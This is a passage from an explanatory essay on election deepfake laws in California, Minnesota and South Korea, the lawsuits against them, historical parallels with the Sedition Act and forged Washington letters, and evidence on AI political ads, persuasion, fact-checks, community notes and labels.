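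AB 2655 applied to websites and apps with at least a million users in California. It required them to respond to each report of an election deepfake within 36 hours, and to label material that met the law's definition or remove it within 72 hours.

Mendez struck this law down on 5 August 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported the next day. He relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Federal law overrides a conflicting state law. He did not decide whether the California law violated the First Amendment.

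According to *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (Kurtzberg, Abrams and colleagues, 2026), the ruling treated deciding whether to take down a post as a publisher's decision and adding a label as similar to editing. The duty to handle reports depended on the other two duties, so it failed with them. Mendez also thought that platforms would remove too much in order to avoid lawsuits, because they could not know what every politician had said. At least 866 people in the 2026 elections counted as candidates under AB 2655, and the law did not define "elected official".

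X's immunity under section 230 would not have helped Kohls defend his own video, because the law protects a service from liability for other people's words and he had written the video's words himself. The ruling also does not mean that the Constitution protects deepfakes, because Mendez left the free speech question open. Congress could amend section 230 to let states impose duties like California's, and courts would then have to decide that question.

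California appealed on 19 September 2025. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* describes the coalition defending the ruling, which includes X, the video platform Rumble and the Bee. According to X, the state argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers because they have no choice but to act when a reported fake meets the definition. Kurtzberg and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide whether it meets the definition, and that the state's lawyers would not do so for the Harris video. X has the stronger argument, because a platform required to remove only the posts that meet the definition must still judge which ones do.

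The appeal concerns AB 2655, and no party asks the court in its briefs to revive AB 2839. The lawyers' page for *Kohls v. Bonta* lists the answering briefs of 11 March 2026 as the latest filings and shows no decision.

### Minnesota's more neutral law

Minnesota's 2023 law, section 609.771, bans deepfakes published without the subject's consent. It covers people who intend either to injure a candidate or to "influence the result" of an election, so it can apply to flattering fakes as well as hostile ones. If Hale's supporters published the river rescue deepfake without her consent, the law would cover them just as it would cover opponents who published a hostile one.

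The consent rule brings some of the bias back. Hale might well agree to a video that makes her look heroic, which would make it legal, but she would be unlikely to agree to one in which she abandons a child. A defender of the rule can reply that people normally control the use of their own face and voice. That is a good reason for the rule if the law exists to protect the person depicted, but a weaker one if it exists to protect voters, whom a fake deceives whether or not its subject approved.

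The penalties are heavier than California's. An offender can receive 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, or five years and $10,000 in aggravated cases. Amendments in 2024 extended the ban to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and to the period of absentee voting. They also require a state or local candidate convicted under the law to forfeit the nomination or office. The Sedition Act had no such penalty, and Matthew Lyon kept his seat in Congress after his conviction. One of the amendments made the law milder by requiring prosecutors to show that the accused knew the item was a deepfake or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Previously, they only had to show that the accused reasonably should have known.

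### Why the courts refused to block it

Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had reposted Musk's copy of the Harris video, sued Minnesota on 27 September 2024. Judge Laura Provinzino opened the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) with the election of 1800, when Jefferson's allies suggested that Adams was a woman and Adams's allies spread a rumour that Jefferson was dead. She did not mention that federal courts jailed two of Adams's critics in 1800.

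Provinzino held that Kohls lacked standing (the legal right to bring the case) because nothing he had posted broke the law. Section 609.771 covers only deepfakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them. In her view, no reasonable person would believe Kohls's videos, because he labelled them as parody.

Franson did have standing, because she had shared the same Harris video without the label, and Provinzino thought a reasonable person could have believed that copy. Provinzino noted that Governor Newsom and Senator Amy Klobuchar had considered Musk's post realistic. Newsom's reaction is weak evidence that the video fooled anyone, since he had complained that someone had manipulated the voice. Franson had also shared a picture of Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, waving so hard that his forearms flew off. Provinzino was "quite confident" that this picture was legal.

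But Franson had voted for the law herself, and had waited more than 16 months after the legislature passed it before asking for an emergency order. Provinzino concluded that the harm could not be so urgent and was partly Franson's own doing. She therefore refused the injunction without deciding whether the law was constitutional, but promised that a decision would "eventually be made".

On 9 February 2026 a federal appeals court agreed. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) wrote that the court did not exist "to dispense guidance" on questions it had no need to answer. He rejected Franson's argument that time should be counted from the 2024 amendments, saying that they had changed only the law's timing and penalties. He overlooked the change to the required state of mind, but it would not have helped her because it made the law less threatening.

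The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents both plaintiffs, asked the full appeals court to reconsider. It objected that the word "parody" appeared only in the title of Kohls's video, not in the video itself, and that the statute has no exception for labelled material. The objection has some force, because courts have in effect given satirists an exception that is not in the statute. That exception no longer protects the video when someone reposts it without the title, so the same video can be legal on Kohls's page but arguably criminal on Franson's.

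Kohls's lawyers might have done better with different evidence. He told the appeals court that he also posted unlabelled videos, but he had given the trial court no proof of any. Two months after Provinzino's order, his lawyers wrote in California that he had published an unlabelled mock advertisement made of Biden's gaffes. That advertisement may not have helped, since they did not say it used AI.

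One of the state's experts, a professor whose statement argued that replies could not adequately counter deepfakes, had used ChatGPT and cited an article that did not exist. The attorney general, Keith Ellison, asked to file a corrected version, but the judge excluded the statement, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). The false citation did not affect the injunction decision, which was based on Franson's delay.

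### *X Corp. v. Ellison*

X also challenged the Minnesota law in 2025. In July, Judge Provinzino put X's constitutional claims on hold until the appeal in Kohls's case was over, but let X argue that section 230 overrode the law (Internet Cases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). The same argument succeeded in California a month later.

The claim failed in Minnesota on 2 December 2025, again for lack of standing. Minnesota's law applies only to people who knowingly or recklessly distribute a deepfake, intending to injure a candidate or influence an election. *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the judge's finding that X had not shown it ever acted with that intent. X had described itself as indifferent to why its users posted things, and its lawyer admitted the point at the hearing, according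 to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

The results differed between the two states largely because the laws are worded differently. California's AB 2655 imposed duties directly on platforms, so X was clearly at risk. Minnesota's Section 609.771 is aimed at people with a political purpose, and a company that denies having one has little basis for claiming to fear prosecution. The Minnesota ruling went against X, but it contains a finding that would help X's defence if the state ever prosecuted it.

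The appeals court has since refused to rehear Kohls's case, and the trial court is holding it for possible coordination with X's. Minnesota can therefore still enforce its law, but neither court has upheld it.

### Who has complained, and with what result

Prosecutors charged about thirty people under the Sedition Act in less than three years for what they had said or written. By contrast, most of the best-documented cases under American AI content laws began when a speaker or platform sued a state before anyone had tried to punish them.

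| Law | Who acted, and against whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montana, SB 25 | Candidates, and perhaps their allies, filed three complaints against Dan Bartel or his committee | The regulator promised to dismiss them, and a judge temporarily barred enforcement against Bartel and his committee |
| California, AB 2839 | Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert sued the state | Permanent order protecting the three plaintiffs |
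| California, AB 2655 | X, Rumble, Kohls, the Bee and Rickert sued the state | Permanent order protecting X and Rumble; the state has appealed |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | The Bee and Dawn O'Brien sued the state | Permanent order against enforcement; no appeal |
| Minnesota, section 609.771 | Kohls and Franson sued state and county officials | Injunction refused; constitutional claims undecided |
| Minnesota, section 609.771 | X sued the attorney general | Platform immunity claim failed; constitutional claims undecided |
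| New Mexico, labelling rule | The Bee sued the state | Under way in August 2026 |

Only the Montana case began with formal complaints against a speaker. In Minnesota, neither Kohls nor Franson had received a penalty, and the prosecutor in Franson's county swore that he was not investigating anyone under the law. None of the cases in the table led to a conviction. New Hampshire used older election laws to prosecute the man behind a robocall that used a cloned Biden voice.

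These cases are far too few to show whether officials favour their own party. In Montana, Republicans accused a fellow Republican, and the regulator eventually sided with him. In California, a Democratic governor threatened Kohls, a critic of a Democrat, but the plaintiffs' account of the case includes no lawsuit against him under AB 2839. Repeating the comparison made for 1798 would require the complaints regulators receive in every state, including those they dismiss, and the party of each person involved.

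The court cases are also a poor sample because advocacy groups choose their clients. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute represents Kohls, Franson and Bartel. Alliance Defending Freedom represents the Bee and Rickert, and represented O'Brien in Hawaii. Both groups mainly take up conservative causes, so their clients' politics do not show that these laws mostly restrict conservatives. Sensible lawyers also pick sympathetic plaintiffs for test cases, such as a satirist who labeled his video. None of these plaintiffs had faked a candidate's confession and passed it off as a leaked recording. Judges have therefore considered the laws mainly in cases about the speech that is hardest to justify restricting.

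The same record can understate the laws' effects. Rickert told the California court that she had wanted to repost Kohls's videos but did not because of AB 2839. A list of cases would not include someone who made the same decision without a lawyer, a person who deleted a post after a warning letter, or a campaign that abandoned an advertisement because its lawyer was nervous.

### South Korea's ban

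South Korea has used its law much more. In December 2023 its National Assembly banned realistic AI-made audio, images and video in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote. The ban took effect in January 2024. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, roughly $35,000. Before the 90-day period, campaigns may use such material if they label it.

The Korean ban avoids the viewpoint problem in California's law because it applies whether or not a fake harms anyone. It covers both praise and attacks, and labeling a fake does not make it legal once the 90 days have begun. A candidate cannot even publish a realistic AI version of himself. In Hale's case, the ban would make both river videos illegal, along with a harmless clip of her digital double reading out her tax policy.

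The National Election Commission found 129 violations in the first three weeks, and 388 by the end of the campaign for the parliamentary election of April 2024. For the presidential election of June 2025, it found more than 10,000. The commission mostly asked for the posts to be deleted, and criminal cases were rare. The figures are therefore closer to a count of removed posts than of defendants, and one person may account for many of them.

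The increase probably reflects both better technology and a more determined search, but the totals don't show how much each contributed. They also don't show how many of the posts attacked a candidate and how many praised one, or which parties' supporters made them. Even when a rule treats every viewpoint alike on paper, officials can search harder for violations on one side, as Pickering did when he ordered a prosecutor to read the *Richmond Examiner*.

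## Fabricated evidence: whether a deepfake differs from a seditious libel

Opponents of AI content laws often bring up the Sedition Act without explaining how the comparison is supposed to work. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. The Sedition Act punished only political writing that was false and malicious, and it let the accused prove the truth.
2. Officials and juries used it against the opposition anyway, often over opinions.
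3. They could do this because each verdict depended on whether a political claim was false and what its author intended, and people with a stake in the answer decided both.
4. AI content laws put the same questions to the same kinds of people.
5. So AI content laws will be abused too.

The text of the Act and the record of its trials support the first two statements. The explanation in the third is harder to prove from one law that lasted less than three years. Trials during the First World War give it some support, because jurors treated a disputed account of why America was fighting as a false statement of fact, even though the government had the burden of proof. But the explanation cannot hold for every law under which a jury must decide falsity and intent. Juries decide both in cheque forgery trials, and political parties have rarely used that charge against their critics. The Sedition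 Act was dangerous because of the kind of claim juries had to judge, such as whether John Adams was an aristocrat. The comparison therefore depends on whether judging a deepfake is more like judging a forged cheque or Thomas Cooper's handbill.

The conclusion is also too strong. The history of one law can show that a similar law is open to abuse, but not that officials will abuse it.

### Counterfeit evidence

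California's lawyers made the fullest case for the difference in September 2024, when they asked Judge Mendez not to block AB 2839. Bonta, Binsacca and colleagues (2024) argued in *Opposition to Plaintiff’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* that the law was "not about misinformation". It covered only audio and visual media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record, so it did not apply to letters to the editor or other written posts. Anyone could still depict Donald Trump or Kamala Harris on the moon in Neil Armstrong's place, because no reasonable viewer would think it had happened.

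A defender can go further and argue that a deepfake fabricates evidence. When a writer calls Governor Ruth Hale corrupt, he offers a conclusion, and readers can ask for his evidence. A fake video of her confessing to a $10,000 bribe looks like that evidence. Voters who distrust every newspaper may still trust a recording, and because the video makes no argument, Hale cannot answer it with a better one. On this view, a deepfake damages the debate that the First Amendment protects, as a forged exhibit damages a trial.

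A fake like that is closer to forgery than to seditious libel. But some deepfakes are used to make an argument. Dan Bartel used a picture of a legislator beside a petrol pump priced at an arm and a leg to comment on the cost of fuel, and Christopher Kohls used an imitation of Harris to attack her fitness for office.

Richard Painter, a law professor and former chief White House ethics lawyer, also thinks deepfakes threaten elections, and he defines them narrowly. Painter (2023), in *Deepfake 2024*, counts only AI-made video or audio in which identifiable people realistically appear to do or say things they did not, without their consent. He excludes cartoons and ordinary splicing that cuts out a candidate's qualifying remarks, which he calls "an old trick in elections". He expects bans to face practical and constitutional problems, especially if they carry criminal penalties, and would rather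 have experts issue quick public warnings.

One of Painter's examples shows how hard it is to keep a law within that definition. He imagines a fake news report in which an invented newsreader says, over genuine footage of President Biden meeting Chinese leaders, that they have agreed on an invasion of Taiwan. The video doesn't imitate a real person's face or voice, so it falls outside his definition, though he accepts that it could be just as worrying. A legislature that wants to prevent all such harm will be tempted to restrict false statements in general, not only forged recordings.

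### George Washington's forged letters

Political forgery is older than the Constitution. In 1777 a pamphlet appeared in London containing seven private letters that George Washington supposedly wrote the previous summer, while he commanded the American army. Five were addressed to Lund Washington at George Washington's Mount Vernon estate, one to his stepson and one to his wife. Holan (2022) explains in *When George Washington fought misinformation* that the letters portrayed him as secretly sympathising with the British monarchy and believing the American cause was doomed. The forger included convincing details about Washington's life as a Virginia farmer.

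The pamphlet also claimed that the British had captured Washington's enslaved servant, William "Billy" Lee, with the letters in a bag. Scholars have suspected John Randolph, Virginia's attorney general under its last royal governor, and John Vardill, a clergyman, of forging them.

The forgery did not fool people close to Washington. Richard Henry Lee, a Virginia politician, wrote to him that the forger had no doubt earned "a good beef steak from his masters". Washington privately told Lee in February 1778 that he had written "not one word" of the letter addressed to his wife, according to GenealogyBank's *Revolutionary Fake News*. He made no public statement.

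The letters reappeared in 1795, when Washington was president and Republicans were attacking the Jay Treaty with Britain. Benjamin Franklin Bache, whose newspaper John Allen would read aloud in the House three years later, reprinted them in Philadelphia. His preface said he was copying a Boston edition, but according to the catalogue of Thomas Jefferson's library at Monticello, no such edition existed. Jefferson wrote "spurious" on the title page of his own copy. Boston 1775's *“He was Billy, and the old servant of General Washington”?* (2020), a post on a history blog, suggests that the printers of 1795 were stirring up trouble, not necessarily vouching for the letters. The invented Boston edition makes that excuse harder to accept in Bache's case.

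Washington did not answer until the end of his presidency. In *Letter from George Washington to Timothy Pickering (March 3, 1797)*, he listed the seven letters by date and called them "a base forgery". He gave two facts that his old officers could confirm: the enemy had never held Billy Lee and had never captured any of Washington's baggage. He wrote that he had not thought a denial necessary before because he relied on his fellow citizens' confidence in him. Newspapers around the country printed the denial, and copies were soon inside the pamphlets.

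The forgery seems to have failed. Washington kept his command during the war, and the Jay Treaty took effect despite Bache's pamphlet. However, nobody measured what readers believed, and the letters may still have done harm. William Ferraro, an editor of Washington's papers, told Holan that the attacks upset Washington badly and were a major reason he wanted to leave politics.

The episode weakens the claim that forged political evidence is a new problem needing new powers. The 1777 forgery already combined a false provenance, a real person's name and plausible private details, and Washington defeated it with a few checkable facts and no prosecution. But he was the most trusted man in the country and was not running for office, so he could wait nearly two years to respond. A little-known candidate for a state legislature who appears in a faked video five days before the vote has neither that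 public trust nor the time to wait.

If the Sedition Act had been in force in 1795, it would have covered Bache's pamphlet, and a conviction would have been easier to defend than any the Federalists won. The Act's fault was that it gave officials the same power over rude opinions as over forged letters, not that it applied to forgeries. Pickering, who received Washington's denial, later used that power mostly against opinions.

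### Real recordings that someone calls fake

California's lawyers described the fakes covered by the state's law as "demonstrably false", which is true of many of them. The state also required anyone who sued to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, whereas in 1800 Cooper bore the burden of proof.

Proving that something is a deepfake may get harder. Bonta and colleagues noted that in 2018 researchers found that people in deepfakes did not blink normally, but soon afterwards deepfakes included blinking. By 2023 a professor could make a deepfake of himself in eight minutes for $11. The state gave these examples to show how easily voters could be deceived, but judges would also have to examine these increasingly realistic fakes.

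The ability to fake recordings also helps people deny real ones, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Suppose a clerk films Hale actually taking the money, and she says the video is AI-made. A law against deepfakes also lets her sue the clerk. She ought to lose at trial, since she has to prove that the video is fake, but that burden protects the clerk less before trial, and he may take the video down rather than pay a lawyer in October. John Nicholas had the same fear for honest printers in 1798.

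### How fast a fake spreads

The Federalists argued that replies came too late, and California made the same argument with better reason. California's main example was the robocall of January 2024, in which a copy of Biden's voice urged thousands of New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. A New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact. The day before the vote, journalists were already reporting that the call was fake. The consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million federal fine and 13 felony charges under laws that were not specific to deepfakes. He admitted arranging the call, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him in 2025.

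The state also told Judge Mendez that correcting deepfakes can be ineffective or even counterproductive. The studies it cited tested claims of voter fraud rather than deepfakes. One found that such claims reduced confidence in elections and that fact-checks did not measurably repair the damage. This is evidence about ordinary political falsehood, most of which AB 2839 did not cover. If it justifies a ban, it justifies a much wider one than AB 2839, of the sort that the state said it had not passed.

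Falsehoods do spread faster now than in 1798, and the forged proclamation of 1864 shows that a fake can do harm within hours. But speed mainly supports restrictions in the last few days of a campaign. It does little to justify California's 120-day period, and even less to justify Hawaii's first law, which ran from February to November.

### Civil penalties and modern courts

AB 2839 relied on civil lawsuits, and its defenders argued that an unclear law matters less when nobody can go to prison for breaking it. This partly answers the comparison with Matthew Lyon, but Maryland and Minnesota allow prison terms. Civil cases can also be severe, as L. B. Sullivan's verdict against *The New York Times* showed, and a candidate's supporters can bring one without persuading a prosecutor.

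The biggest change is in the courts. James Callender had no general right to appeal, and the judge who tried him would not let the jury consider whether the Sedition Act was constitutional. Kohls could challenge California's law before anyone had sued him under it, and the judge applied strict scrutiny and a rule that grew out of the Sedition Act's failure. Formal judicial independence does not explain the difference, because federal judges already had life tenure in the 1790s.

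This is a good reason to expect fewer unjust convictions than in 1800, but it is a poor defence of the laws, because courts have mostly protected speakers by blocking them from being enforced. A judge struck down AB 2839, for example. The protection also comes slowly. Bartel got his injunction after the primary, and Minnesota's law remains in force while challenges to it continue.

The comparison with 1798 is therefore weakest for a law that covers only forged recordings presented as real. It is much stronger when liability also depends on whether the fake might hurt a candidate's "electoral prospects", or whether its maker meant to injure a reputation. Cooper's and Lyon's juries had to answer such questions, which do not arise with a forged cheque.

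### Counting deepfakes in 2024

When the Federalists said that lies were endangering the government, Albert Gallatin asked them for proof. California offered more evidence than the Federalists did. Its brief cited a research database that listed 114 political deepfake incidents worldwide by late January 2024 and more than 400 by late September, though these counts do not measure the incidents' effect on voters.

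In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan analyzed every case of AI use that *Wired* had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Candidates or their supporters had used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of these they apparently wanted to improve their materials, not to mislead voters. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages for an AI clone of his voice to read to voters, and told them he was doing so.

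For each of the 39 deceptive cases, the two men estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, using actors, voice impersonators or ordinary editing software. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. In India, someone used simple cuts to remove the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project separately found that "cheap fakes" like this appeared seven times as often as AI-made content in the American election.

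*Wired* could list only the cases that came to light, and another tracker had 133 for a slightly longer period. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they were evaluating their own prediction. Still, the cost estimates suggest that a law aimed at AI alone would miss most fakes. California's law covered any digital alteration, so it could have applied to the Gandhi edit, which Painter's definition would exclude.

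In 2020, Soubhik Barari and two co-authors showed several thousand Americans a fabricated scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren. Up to half of those who saw the deepfake video believed it, but people were just as likely to believe the same story in text or audio, according to results published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025. The experiment supports the state's worry that voters will believe a fake, but not its assumption that video is uniquely convincing. Today's fakes are much better than those available in 2020, however.

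The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* also argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on election results. PolitiFact's review of 2024 reported that AI did not drive two of the main falsehoods before election day, about immigrants eating pets and about the federal response to hurricanes. But an image can inflame partisans even when nobody believes it, and the review quoted Daniel Schiff, a political scientist who studies deepfakes, as saying that deepfakes had seemed to stir up "partisan animus" quite effectively.

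Hidden deepfakes may be rare partly because people fear the consequences. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of how people make and fight such material, found that influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it to promote someone, to limit legal and reputational risks. This supports the case for regulation, since it suggests that the law can discourage the most deceptive uses without many prosecutions. But the study does not show that new laws were needed, as defamation law and the fear of a bad reputation may have been enough.

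### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used far more AI in 2026. The counts in the table are running totals. The Wesleyan Media Project published the first in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the second in September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). For October, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the number of ads, *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (Political Wire, 2026) gives the party share, and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the share with a notice. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the final total.

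| Date | AI ads found | Spending | From the Republican side | Carried an AI notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 70% | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| Mid-October | 220 | At least $137 million | More than 80% | Less than 30% |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million | 90% | Not given |

The final figure was more than 3,000 times the spending of 2024, but the 2024 total must have been only about $60,000. The project found the ads through news reports, AI notices and its own staff's checks, so it certainly missed some. The totals also include harmless uses. In late October, Dale Leal reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that the effect on voters was still unknown, and the later spending figure does not measure it.

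The party figures help show whether enforcement is even-handed. If a state with a strict labelling law had punished ten campaigns in 2026 and nine were Republican, the imbalance could have come from bias or from Republicans making most of the ads. The Wesleyan figures give a rough baseline for comparison, which nobody has for the newspapers of 1798, but they measure the use of AI rather than deception.

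Many of the ads attacked candidates by association. Republicans used AI to show opponents next to unpopular Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to Political Wire. In January, Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, posted a video of his rival for the Republican Senate nomination, John Cornyn, dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Paxton's post tied it to a remark in which Cornyn had called Crockett his "dance partner". Hardly anyone would mistake the dance for news footage. A still picture of a candidate beside Clinton at a reception is more deceptive, because politicians often attend receptions.

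The best-known deepfake of the campaign came from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which released an ad in March featuring James Talarico, a Texas state representative and Democratic candidate for the U.S. Senate. The ad showed an AI-made Talarico reading posts from the real Talarico's X account. PolitiFact found that the posts were genuine, but he had never filmed himself reading them. The fake also commented on them with approval, saying "So true. So true." The words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

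The ad fits neither side's account very well, because it was both an argument and fabricated evidence. The committee wanted voters to judge Talarico by his own words, but it invented a performance in which he looked back on those words with satisfaction. A ban would have restricted the committee little, since it could have shown screenshots of the posts instead. But Talarico could not have answered the ad by simply denying it, as Washington answered Bache, because he had written the posts. Texas's ban applies only in the 30 days before an election, so it would not have covered the ad for most of the time between March and November.

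After another group published AI ads about Talarico in June, his campaign accused "special interests in DC" of distorting his likeness because they could not rely on facts. He was a challenger attacked by the party that held the White House, and in that respect his position was closer to Lyon's than to Adams's. Unlike the Sedition Act, a law that protected him would have protected the opposition.

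### AI-written text

The strongest evidence that AI can change political opinions comes from written conversations, which most AI content laws do not cover. In experiments that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model to be persuasive increased its effect by as much as 51%. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

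That same month, a team including David Rand published experiments in *Nature* in which people talked to a chatbot that supported a particular candidate. A chatbot that argued for Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about four points on a 100-point scale, more than a typical campaign video does. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opposing voters was about ten points. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a campaign would first have to persuade busy voters to talk to its chatbot. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that AI lowers the cost of producing misinformation, but not the cost of getting people to read it.

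A legislator who sets priorities by the size of the measured effect might therefore want to regulate text before video. But the argument that a deepfake is forged evidence doesn't apply to most text. If a chatbot tells a voter that Hale has ruined the state's hospitals, its statement isn't presented as a recording. To punish the chatbot's owner, a court would have to decide whether Hale had ruined the hospitals. It would again be judging claims like Cooper's, whether a person or a machine had written them.

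Some AI-written text misrepresents its origin. Suppose a campaign uses a chatbot to write 10,000 letters to newspapers from voters who do not exist, each accusing Hale of taking a bribe. The state could punish the campaign for inventing the voters without having to prove anything about the bribe. If the campaign published the accusation under its own name, Hale could sue for defamation.

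## Counterspeech, labels and narrow bans

The judges who blocked AI content laws in California and Hawaii said the states had less restrictive ways to protect elections. A state can rebut a fake, require a label on it, or ban only a few kinds of lie. The Sedition Act failed for reasons that could also apply to a milder law. Officials decided what was true, the harm was vaguely defined, the law protected people in office, and their allies enforced it.

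### Answering a falsehood

Counterspeech means answering a falsehood with denial, correction or argument instead of punishment, as George Washington did when he disowned the forged letters in 1797. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1927 that if there is time to expose a falsehood by discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence". This is the best-known statement of the idea, though people often quote it without the condition about time.

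Anyone can reply to a lie, so counterspeech needs no official judge of truth and no legal definition of harm. But it can favour incumbents, because a governor can call a press conference to deny a fake, while an unknown challenger may struggle to interest a single reporter. Counterspeech can also give the state too large a role. Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California suggested that California could fund education about AI or form committees to combat deceptive election content. A committee that only publishes corrections cannot jail anyone, but if it ruled on a campaign advertisement in October, the side it favoured would quote the ruling until election day.

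Corrections change what people believe. In 2020 Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Belief in the false claims fell in all four countries, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Cameron Martel and David Rand later pooled 21 experiments with more than 14,000 Americans. Fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Belief fell by about 13% even among people who trusted fact-checkers least.

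Correcting a false story does not always repair the damage to a person's reputation. Emily Thorson, a political scientist, gave people a damaging false story about a fictional candidate and then corrected it immediately. Readers accepted the correction but still thought less of the candidate than people who had never seen the story. If Governor Ruth Hale proves that her taped confession is fake, some voters may believe her and still think less of her.

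### Notes written by the crowd

X lets volunteers write short notes on misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it to the public only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States and adopted a similar system.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a weighted average of posts that had spread in a similar way but never received a note. Once a note appeared, reposts fell by 46.1%. Over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only 11.6%, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. The average post with a note still drew 2.73 million views, against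 an estimated 2.89 million without one.

The delay explains much of the difference. Notes that appeared within 12 hours cut a post's total reposts by about a quarter, but notes that took more than 47 hours cut them by 0.1%. About half of the notes took longer than 23 hours. At that speed, a fake confession posted on the evening before an election would usually reach voters without a note. But Slaughter and colleagues found some of the largest reductions on posts whose notes raised concerns about altered media.

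Other evidence is less consistent. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one team that first found notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, but later found no effect on engagement. It also cites an experiment in which people, whatever their politics, trusted notes more than bare warnings such as "Checked by fact-checkers".

X has since used AI to write notes faster. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. The daily number of notes shown has grown by 86% since X admitted AI writers in September 2025. A typical post in the widest feed available to AI writers now appears there about three hours after publication, and a tenth of the feed's posts appear within nine minutes. But a note effectively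 needs at least ten human ratings before the public sees it, so a correction that AI writes in minutes can still be delayed until enough volunteers have rated it.

Miller and colleagues work for the company whose system they evaluated. The scoring method and ratings are public, so outsiders can check for bias, and human raters still decide which notes appear. But the company supplies the AI that writes notes and can change the rules. Its founder, Elon Musk, reposted the Harris parody without saying it was a parody. A crowd of raters with opposing views is harder to capture than a government commission, but a private owner with political interests still controls the system the raters use.

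### When the reply comes too late

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes speed and coverage as persistent problems for Community Notes. A correction also has to reach the people who saw or heard the falsehood. No one can attach a note to a telephone call, and a voter who heard a fake call on Sunday may not read the correction in Monday's newspaper.

In an interview for First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?*, the journalism professor Jeremy Littau argued that small races are the most vulnerable to deepfakes because they depend on a local newspaper to investigate them. The United States had lost 2,500 newspapers since 2005. This is a stronger objection to relying on counterspeech than any the Federalists offered, since they had plenty of newspapers to reply in. It also supports remedies other than punishment, such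 as paying for local reporting or giving candidates a direct line to platforms and broadcasters in the last week of a campaign.

### What courts have said about labels

Before the rulings against California, Littau's co-author Daxton Stewart, a lawyer and journalism professor, told First Amendment Watch that mandatory labels were the rule most likely to survive in court. He compared them to the rule that political advertisements must name who paid for them, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United* (2010).

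California lost partly because of the size of its label, which would have filled the screen on many videos. Mendez compared it with a health warning that another court had rejected for taking up 20% of an advertisement. He wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke". Even a true label can be too great a burden if it displaces the speaker's own message. Fixed wording, such as Montana's, creates a related problem because the state chooses the words satirists must use to explain themselves.

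California offered to drop the size requirement. Mendez refused to save the law that way, because the remaining rule would have required labels on satire but not on videos meant to deceive people. In 2024 Mendez had left in force a lighter rule requiring spoken labels on audio, but he struck it down in 2025 because it applied only to candidates who made fakes of themselves.

Requiring a small label on all realistic fakes would avoid both faults, but the requirement might not survive in court. Mendez applied strict scrutiny to compulsory labels on political speech, even those that only disclose a fact, and refused to treat labels on satire like campaign finance disclosures. A label requirement is more likely to survive if it covers paid campaign advertisements, because viewers already expect an official notice on them and the sponsor is usually a committee with lawyers.

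### What labels do to viewers

Florida's label states that someone used AI, while Michigan's states that the item shows speech or conduct that did not occur. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested both approaches on a mock social media site with 7,579 Americans. All the labels made people less likely to believe a post's claims. Labels that only mentioned AI did little to stop people engaging with a post, but warnings that the post might mislead them had a stronger effect.

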